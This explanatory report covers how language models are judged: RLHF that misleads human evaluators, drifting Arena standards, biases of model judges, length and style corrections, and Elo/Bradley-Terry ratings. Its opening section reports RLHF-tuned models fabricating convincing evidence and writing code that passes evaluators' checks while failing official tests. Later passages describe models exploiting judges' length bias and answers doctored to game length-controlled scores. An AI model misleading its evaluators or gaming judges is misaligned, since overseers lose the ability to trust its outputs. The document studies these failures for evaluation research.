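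The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgements. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without telling evaluators which version had produced an answer. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

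Approval rose in all three settings while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
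|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF with the first reward used for the reading task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the increase, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the tuned model.

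The tuned reading model made up evidence that looked relevant, while the evidence the original model made up was sometimes nonsensical. The tuned programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

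Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produced this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading task's passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passage. Neither the policy nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so a persuasive argument was the main way to earn a higher reward.

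Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the whole passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often work under the same limits. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper does not mention this choice.

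The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it does not affect the original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the tuned models. The size of the effect in a well-designed pipeline remains unknown. The original setup most resembles cases where neither the model nor its judge can work out the right answer, which may happen when questions are hard and time is short. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

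### Rising standards

A judge's standards can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracks how verdicts on the same pairs of models changed over time. From 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, it keeps only those comparing two "frozen" models, which gives 2,231 pairs. Frozen models are dated versions that companies publish as unchanging and models with fixed, downloadable weights.

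The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both calendar years, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. But people who chose one answer picked the stronger model's about as often as before. In 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13).

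Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. A voter presses "both are bad" when the better of the two answers falls short of what the voter considers acceptable. A voter who scores the answers 6 and 5 picks the first if the threshold is 4 but rejects both if it is 7, even though the first is still better. Voters can choose the better answer by comparing the two, but to judge whether either is good enough they need an outside standard. They form that standard partly from other AI systems they have used, so the same answer seems worse as those systems improve.

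The threshold alone does not guarantee a stable ranking. If a higher threshold mostly removed votes that the stronger model used to win, that model's share of the remaining decisive votes would fall. Its share did fall in the first months after the data begin in May 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below the May level, though there were few voters and few models then. The evidence that relative verdicts are stable therefore comes mainly from 2024.

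Harder questions could also have caused the rise, since Arena's visitors write their own prompts. The public data leaves out the text of the prompts but includes their languages and difficulty labels. Controlling for these reduced the trend only to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. The trend also held between changes to the website and for models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes hidden changes by the companies that run those models a less likely cause.

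A change in who votes cannot explain the rise by itself, because individual voters became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among those seen over at least a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise with long experience rather than from contrast with the previous comparison. The record identifies voters by network address, so an apparent individual may sometimes be several people. It is also unclear from the record whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws.

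The drift can still move a win rate towards 50% if "both are bad" counts as a tie, or half a win. If a stronger model wins 66% of decisive votes, its win rate falls from 61.2% to 59.0% when decisive votes drop from 70% to 56% of all votes.

Frozen pairs can correct the absolute verdicts because most of the drift is common to all models. Suppose "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rise from 15% in January to 23% in June, while the share on frozen pairs without that model rises by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points leaves 16%, so only one point of the rise is specific to that model's pairs.

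Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frequently judged models, estimating each model's correction from pairs that did not include that model. Before the correction, 17 had a significant upward trend, and a company watching these figures might have concluded that its model was getting worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Frozen models still receive new prompts, so a stricter reference would be a fixed set of prompts and answers that new voters judge each month. Users' standards really have risen, so a company that wants to know whether users are satisfied today also needs the uncorrected figure.

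### Blind votes from many people

Arena's public voting limits two weaknesses of human judges. It hides the models' names until after the vote, so a company's reputation cannot sway the result. It also draws so many voters that one person's carelessness or odd taste has little effect on the total; the frozen pairs alone drew votes from nearly 400,000 network addresses. These are good reasons to prefer such votes to the opinions of a few people who know which model they are judging.

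Neither point deals with a bias that most voters share. Hiding the name leaves the tone in the text. In a Bradley-Terry model, such a bias adds a term to the difference in quality:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b(s_A − s_B)),

where q is quality, s is assertiveness and b is how strongly the average voter favours it. Suppose A's answers are slightly worse, with a quality difference of −0.2, but one point more assertive, and b is 0.5. Without the bias A would win 45% of the time, and with it A wins 57%. Random errors differ from voter to voter and average out, but b has the same sign for most voters and does not. Length and formatting can enter the formula in the same way. The bias cancels when two models are equally assertive, so it does most harm when one developer has tuned for votes and the other has not.

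Combining several people's verdicts can make a shared error worse, because majority voting improves accuracy only when individual judges are right more than half the time. After the model was trained with the first reading reward, Wen and colleagues' evaluators recognised a wrong answer only about 35% of the time. If each evaluator had that chance on every wrong answer, independently of the others, a majority of three would recognise it 28% of the time and a majority of eleven about 15%.

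Frozen reference pairs do not remove a constant bias either, because it affects them equally every month and leaves no trend to subtract. Hosking and colleagues and Wen and colleagues could detect their judges' errors only because they could check the votes against other evidence, which was careful fact-checks for Hosking and colleagues and answers known in advance for Wen and colleagues.

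## Language models as judges, and corrections for length and style

A public vote takes time and thousands of participants, so a developer cannot hold one for every checkpoint of a policy. Most automatic comparisons instead use a language model as the judge, which reads a prompt with two answers and outputs a preference. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, report a cost of $20 to test one model on their benchmark, Arena-Hard, whereas Chatbot Arena needs human votes on more than 10,000 prompts per model.

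### One comparison, step by step

Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts that people sent to Chatbot Arena. To choose them, Li and colleagues grouped 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and took two from each of 250 topics. In one prompt with six of the qualities, the user asks for the final speed and the force when a 50,000 kg aeroplane starts at 60 metres per second and accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for 600 metres.

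Each new model's answers are compared with stored answers from the same baseline, an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the prompt and both answers, and is told to work out its own solution before comparing them. It then gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A second call reverses the order of the answers, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these verdicts gives a win rate against the baseline, and a bootstrap gives the confidence interval, usually about two percentage points either side.

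AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), differs at several of these steps. It has 805 simpler instructions and shows the judge each pair of answers once, in random order. The judge outputs a probability of preferring the new model's answer. A probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win, and the win rate is the average over all instructions. MT-Bench asks 80 questions with follow-ups. In its usual mode, GPT-4 grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and the result is an average grade. MT-Bench also has a pairwise mode.

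| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability |
| MT-Bench | 80, multi-turn | None in usual mode | GPT-4 | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | Early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels, both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five levels, with style control |

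All of these were still in use in 2026. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presented software in August that runs them all, along with a version of Arena-Hard translated into 23 languages. But the older baselines have become easier to beat. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B won 78% on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1, but only 50% on v2.0. The original judges are also becoming unavailable. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which judged the translated benchmark, so nobody will be able to repeat those measurements.

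### How closely model judges match people

On MT-Bench in 2023, GPT-4 matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, according to *InspectorRAGet* (2024). The models compared there ranged from very weak to very strong. Lushtaku and colleagues tested newer judges on English prompts answered by 20 Chatbot Arena models that had received many votes, most of them strong and close in quality. Cohen's kappa between a prompted judge and the human voters was between 0.11 and 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the researchers labelled 200 instructions themselves, they reached only 0.2, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the pairs are hard to judge. In three of the languages they examined, they could not rule out that the judge agreed with people only by chance.

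A judge can often disagree with people on single pairs and still rank models well. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight judges compare about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models. When the judge and the human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. Yet the rankings from the judges' verdicts had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, because each model appeared in about 900 pairs and random errors averaged out.

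These figures come from ordinary answers, so they do not show how a judge responds to an output designed to exploit it. An uninformative output, repeated for every prompt, has achieved a high automatic win rate.

### Position bias

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this with pairs of similar answers, produced by sampling GPT-3.5 twice on each question. All the judges tested had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the bias at 5% to 15%, but this range is a rough guide because it summarises documented biases rather than the results of a single new experiment.

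The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A's answer 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.4, and coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. A wins 80% of the time when its answer comes first and 35% when it comes second, for an average of 58%, close to the unbiased figure. If the two answers are equally good, the average is exactly 50%.

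Judging each pair of answers in both orders makes the comparison fair, but it cannot recover information lost to the bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every model 50%. Some evaluators therefore look at the two verdicts separately, and Kargi and Salinas recorded a tie whenever the preferred answer changed with the order. AlpacaEval randomizes the order instead, which needs fewer verdicts and also removes the average advantage of either position, but each verdict still depends on which answer came first.

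### A judge's own answers

Reordering the answers does not help when the judge favours its own answers or those of related models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a range of 10% to 25% for this self-preference, the largest range it reports. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same tendency in judges that handle images as well as text. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may score its own answers highly because they are better, so researchers need an outside reference.

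Li and colleagues used human votes as that reference. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and four Claude models ranked 0.8 places lower. With the combined verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the OpenAI models ranked on average 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking, and the Claude models 0.4 places higher. These shifts are small, and the sample is only nine models.

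A judge can also score other models generously, which looks like self-preference if one checks only the score it gives itself. Dubois and colleagues had three models compare the same answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% with itself as judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate also rose under Mistral Large, from 19.3% to 28.9%, and in both cases the odds of winning rose by a factor of about 1.7. The odds rose less for Claude 3 Opus and an older GPT-4, by factors of 1.3 and 1.2, so self-preference may explain part of Mistral Large's 12.8-point gain. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

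Kargi and Salinas report that changing the judge on Arena-Hard moved Gemini 2.5 from second place to eighth. As of May 2026, its win rate was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with the other. The published intervals, about ±2 and ±2.5 points, cover only sampling error. Gemini 2.5 is one of the benchmark's judges, so self-preference may have contributed to the gap, though two judges with different preferences could also produce such a gap.

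AI feedback can make the comparison circular if the same model labels the training pairs and later judges the tuned policy. Suppose this model's log-odds of preferring an answer rise by 0.4 for each unit of some feature, such as a confident opening. The reward model learns this bias from the labels, and training increases the feature. If the policy ends up 0.2 log-odds better in real quality and 2 units higher on the feature, its win rate against the reference model is 73% with the biased judge and 55% with one that lacks the bias.

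Human labels can reduce the problem during training. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a language model's labels and used its scores to find the pairs that the language model had probably mislabelled. People then labelled some of those pairs, which made the dataset about as accurate as a fully human-labelled one with 6% to 7% of the human effort. For evaluation, the common advice is to use a judge from another model family. This helps only if the second judge does not share the first one's preferences, and many judges prefer long answers.

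### Why tuned answers grow longer

*InspectorRAGet* re-analysed the MT-Bench verdicts and found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both expert annotators and GPT-4. Some of this correlation is justified, because a complete answer often needs more words. *MM-JudgeBias* tested the effect of wordiness alone by rewriting answers to be longer without changing their meaning. This swayed the judges even more than changing the order of the answers did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias also varies by model family, so a correction fitted to one company's judge may not suit another's.

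A reward model fitted to such preferences tends to score longer answers higher. A policy can add text much more easily than it can become more accurate, so training tends to make its answers longer. The same applies to DPO. Developers who choose between checkpoints by their AlpacaEval score further favor longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from length alone. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information or to answer with as much detail as possible, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%, a 41-point difference that came from changing only one line of instructions.

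### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ terms describe how strongly it affects each model.

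The second step keeps all the fitted values but sets ΔL to zero. The length term vanishes, and averaging over the prompts gives

length-controlled win rate = average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

For example, suppose that the last term is zero for some prompt, θ_m − θ_b = −0.5 and φ = 1. If m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the regression predicts that m wins 57% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers the prediction to 38%. If the regression were fitted without a length term, θ_m would include the advantage of the longer answers, so the effect would not be the same.

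The regression can separate the effect of length from the model's strength only because the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If m wins more often on the prompts where its answer is unusually long, φ is positive. If m's answers were always longer by the same amount, the regression could not distinguish the effect of length from greater strength.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the raw win rate by answer length would not guarantee either property.

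| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

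The correction removes most of the instructions' effect on GPT-4 Turbo but less of their effect on the other models. Claude 2.1 still gains 5 points by giving more detail.

Correcting for length removed some large differences on the leaderboard. A tuned Mistral model that used best-of-16 had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the length bias, though they did not follow any model through training.

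The correction created a new way to cheat. To test it, the researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributes the losses to the answers' short length, so it predicts many wins at equal length. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The method now includes a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

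### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People's votes can be corrected in the same way. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the probability that A beats B becomes

σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ),

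where β is a model's strength with style held equal and each γ is the effect of one feature. The feature itself enters as a relative difference, z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), which is then rescaled so that the effects are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. All models share the same γ values, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model.

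Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were rescaled to one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount wins 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long and the formatting coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

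| Model | Rank, no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Three of these models were tied for sixth before the correction, which spread them over 14 ranks. The version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

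Li and colleagues applied almost the same formula to Arena-Hard and tested it with instructions about style. Without style control, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.5 by default and 53.5 when told to give as much detail as possible. With style control, the scores were 41.7 and 39.8, so the instruction no longer raised the score. Telling the model to use as much formatting as possible hardly changed its score without style control, but lowered its score with style control to 34.9. Either the heavy formatting made the answers worse or style control subtracted too much for it.

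### What the corrections cannot separate

These regressions weaken the association between a model's score and the features they control for. On Arena-Hard, the correlation between score and average answer length fell from 0.36 to 0.19. Li and colleagues conclude that models can no longer game the benchmark by changing length or formatting, but they tried only a handful of instructions on three models. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that length could still affect scores on AlpacaEval, where one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long its answers were asked to be.

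A larger problem is that the formulas account for an answer's length but not for what the extra words contribute. Suppose two models both win 60% of votes against the same rival, with answers one standard deviation longer than the rival's. One model uses the extra space for a worked example that readers need, and the other repeats the question. With Arena's coefficient of 0.249, the correction reduces both win rates to 54%. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step explanations can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

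AlpacaEval's separate coefficient for each model does not solve this. If a model's longer answers win because they include a step that its shorter answers omit, φ is positive and the correction removes the gain. The calculation also assumes that an answer could be cut to the baseline's length without changing its quality, which is realistic for padding but not for a proof. For a user who wants brief answers, the corrected score may still be too high for a wordy model, because it treats length as neutral rather than as a drawback.

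The regression corrects only for the features it includes. In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the style terms and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each model's tone. Very positive answers had won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. The rankings changed again, with Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising, so the original style control had left some of the effect of tone in the scores. Neither version corrects for confident wording, which crowdworkers reward even when the facts are wrong.

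Tone can also be part of what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena's *sentiment control*, a republished version of the post, suggests this is because of requests such as "Roast me". In such cases, correcting for tone takes away some of the credit for following the instruction.

Agreement with human votes is the usual evidence that a correction works. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). The Arena votes were uncorrected, so the rise suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than people did, but a bias shared by people and the judge would not show up in this comparison. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% between style-controlled Arena-Hard scores and style-controlled human votes. Both were adjusted in the same way, however, and a shared preference that the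 adjustment leaves out could still raise the correlation.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) built SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests, to check whether the preferences of model judges translate into progress on more concrete measures of alignment. They found no correlation. A suspected bias can be tested more directly by changing only the style of an answer and seeing whether the judge's verdict changes, as *MM-JudgeBias* did with wordier versions. LMSYS planned randomised trials of this kind for length and formatting, because its regression could only describe the answers that models happened to write.

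## How Elo ratings are computed from pairwise votes

A win rate compares two models, but a leaderboard may list dozens. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so the average pair had fewer than 200 votes. If each model has an Elo rating, the difference between any two ratings predicts the win rate for that pair, even if voters never compared the two models directly.

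### From a lead to a win rate

Arpad Elo designed the system for chess players. If model A's rating is D points higher than model B's, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The expected score is the probability of a win, with a tie counting as half.

| Lead in points | 5 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50.7% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% | 90.9% |

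Rating differences add up, but win rates do not. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their comparisons.

The inverse formula turns a win rate W into a lead:

D = 400 · log₁₀(W / (1 − W)).

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to an Elo lead of 301 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with worked examples corresponds to a lead of 156 points. A 100% win rate has no finite Elo equivalent.

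A model can be rated using a single opponent whose rating is known. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a neural network that plays chess in a style the user asks for in words. Badanin rated its versions by having them play the chess engine Stockfish, limited to a strength of 2000, and adding 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S)) to 2000, where S is the share of points won. The first version was rated 1837, so it won about 28% of the points.

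### Updating ratings one vote at a time

Chess ratings change after every game. The online Elo update is

new R = R + K(S − E),

where R is the old rating, S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss) and K controls how far one result can move a rating. Chess commonly uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

Suppose models A and B both start at 1400 and K is 32. A wins the first vote. Its expected score was 0.5, so it gains 16 points and B loses 16, which leaves them at 1416 and 1384. A now has an expected score of 0.546. A second win would add 14.5 points, while a loss would subtract 17.5.

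If A wins six of ten votes, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If A's six wins come first, A finishes at 1397 and B at 1403, so B is ahead despite losing most of the votes. If they come last, A finishes at 1445 and B at 1355. In both cases, the inverse formula converts A's 60% win rate into a lead of 70 points.

The order of the votes affects the final ratings because each update starts from the current ratings, so the influence of older votes fades. This suits chess, where players improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights has the same ability throughout the voting, so the order of the votes contains no information about its ability.

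In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two models, A and B, to measure how the order of votes affects Elo ratings. They shuffled the votes into as many as 10,000 orders and recalculated the ratings for each, starting both models at 1400. The ratings were stable when A won 60% of the votes, but when it won about half, a single order could put the weaker model ahead, and a larger K made the ratings more erratic. Averaging over 100 orders removed most of the instability.

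A very small K causes a different error. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. These win rates put A 7 points above B, and B 191 above C. With a K of 1, B finished 20 points above A even after averaging over 100 orders of the votes, probably because B had gained points from C and A's narrow advantage had not yet made up the difference. With a K of 16, the average put A ahead by the correct 7 points, although each rating had a standard error of about 3. A single order with the same K put B ahead by 41.

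Boubdir and colleagues found a similar pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its votes against the smaller Flan-T5-XL and stayed ahead under every setting. Two versions of the Dolly model split their votes 51 to 49. Their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order of the votes, but steadied when averaged across orders with a small K. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 orders, with a smaller K for closely matched models.

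Averaging the ratings removes only the effect of vote order. If each of the 400 prompts supplied one vote, a 51% win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is too large to determine which Dolly model is better, even if the averaged ratings are stable.

### Fitting all the votes at once

Leaderboards for language models now usually avoid the problem by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together. Each model i has a strength θ_i on a logarithmic scale, and its probability of beating model j is σ(θ_i − θ_j). If N_ij is the number of votes that i won against j, the logarithm of the likelihood is

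Σ [ N_ij · ln σ(θ_i − θ_j) + N_ji · ln σ(θ_j − θ_i) ],

summed over all pairs. The fit finds the strengths that make this sum as large as possible. Only the counts enter the formula, so shuffling the votes changes nothing. Multiplying each θ by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points.

Here is a fit for three models with 100 decisive votes per pair.

| Pair | Votes | Lead from this pair alone | Lead in the fit | Predicted win rate |
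|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 70 | 63 | 58.9% |
| B against C | 70–30 | 147 | 138 | 68.9% |
| A against C | 75–25 | 191 | 201 | 76.1% |

The first two pairs alone imply that A leads C by about 218 points, but the votes between A and C imply a lead of 191. One rating per model cannot match all three results, so the fitted lead is 201. A discrepancy of this size could easily be due to chance, but larger ones can mean that the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong.

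At the best-fitting strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the fit can be checked by counting wins. A won 60 + 75 = 135 votes, and the fit predicts 58.9 + 76.1 = 135. The online update also uses the difference between actual and expected results, S − E, but it changes the ratings after each vote. The Bradley-Terry fit adds up S − E over all the votes and adjusts the ratings until every model's total is zero.

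Chiang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena switched from online Elo ratings to Bradley-Terry coefficients because the coefficients are better for statistical estimation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, chose the same method because online ratings depend on the order of the votes. Their website shows researchers two answers to a question about the scientific literature, and its leaderboard is computed from 20,832 votes. Both leaderboards still label the results Elo ratings or use the Elo scale, so readers cannot tell from the label which method produced a number.

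How ties are counted changes the gaps between ratings. SciArena counts half of the tied votes as wins for each side. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the crowdworker was unsure. If model A wins 60% of decisive votes against model B and 40% of all votes are ties, A leads by 70 points when ties are dropped and by 42 when each tie counts as half a win.

If a model has won every vote, the likelihood keeps increasing as its rating goes up, so the fit gives it no finite rating. Kargi and Salinas subtract a small penalty on large values of θ, which keeps every rating finite.

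### Zero points, anchors and intervals

As with rewards, only the differences between ratings matter, so the analyst has to choose the zero point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to 0, while Kargi and Salinas add 1500 to the converted strengths. In the example above, setting C to 1000 puts B at 1138 and A at 1201. Setting B to 1000 puts C at 862 and A at 1063.

An anchor is a model whose rating the analyst fixes. Its rating has no margin of error, so the uncertainty about its strength appears in the other models' ratings. With C fixed at 0, A's rating is 201 ± 63 and B's is 138 ± 60, using 95% intervals calculated from the likelihood. These intervals overlap widely, but A's lead over B is 63 ± 58, an interval that excludes zero. Both ratings include the same uncertainty about C, which cancels when B's rating is subtracted from A's.

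The fit also uses indirect evidence. A's lead over B would be 70 ± 70 points if it were estimated only from the 100 direct votes between them. Including the votes against C reduces the margin of error to ± 58, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds.

To compute bootstrap intervals, a program resamples the votes repeatedly and refits all the ratings each time. Zhao and colleagues use 100 resamples, which is few for a 95% interval because only the two or three most extreme results on each side determine its ends. To compare two models, the program should record the difference between their ratings in every resample, for the reason shown in the example.

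Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the sandwich estimator, a formula that remains valid for large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation. They adopted the formula because it gave narrower confidence intervals for large samples in a simulation. They also weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that Arena would show that pair, because Arena shows closely matched pairs more often and those pairs would otherwise dominate the fit.

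Arena ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, which is how three models could share sixth place. If the intervals' confidence level is high enough, this rule rarely places a model below its true rank, but it can place one too high. In the three-model example, A and B would share first place even though A's lead is statistically significant.

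### How many votes a small lead needs

For two closely matched models with n decisive votes between them, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the Elo difference is about 347/√n points and the 95% margin of error is about 681/√n points.

Setting the margin to 5 points gives n = (681/5)², or about 18,500 votes. A 10-point margin requires about 4,600 votes, and a 35-point margin about 380. With 18,500 votes, a test has an even chance of detecting a true 5-point lead. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 38,000.

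Many published rating gaps are smaller than their margins of error. On SciArena, as of January 2026, Claude 4.1 Opus was rated 1126 after 341 votes and GPT-5 was rated 1123 after 357. Even 350 direct votes between them would leave a margin of about 36 points, so their order is close to random. Badanin used DPO to make the chess network follow style requests more closely, and its rating rose from 1792 to 1797. Badanin treats that change as noise, since the margin is about 30 points for 1,000 games.

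### Converting rewards into Elo points

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss uses the same kind of scale. A difference of Δr in reward means odds of e^(Δr), and a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400). Setting the two equal and taking natural logarithms gives

D = (400 / ln 10) · Δr ≈ 174 · Δr.

Bai and colleagues use this conversion and describe win rates, Elo ratings and reward scores as conceptually interchangeable.

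The algebra holds for any reward model, but the result predicts people's votes only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that people choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the scores imply. If an overconfident reward model produces score differences twice as large as they should be, a difference of 2 converts to 347 Elo points and a predicted win rate of 88%, while the votes would give 174 points and 73%.

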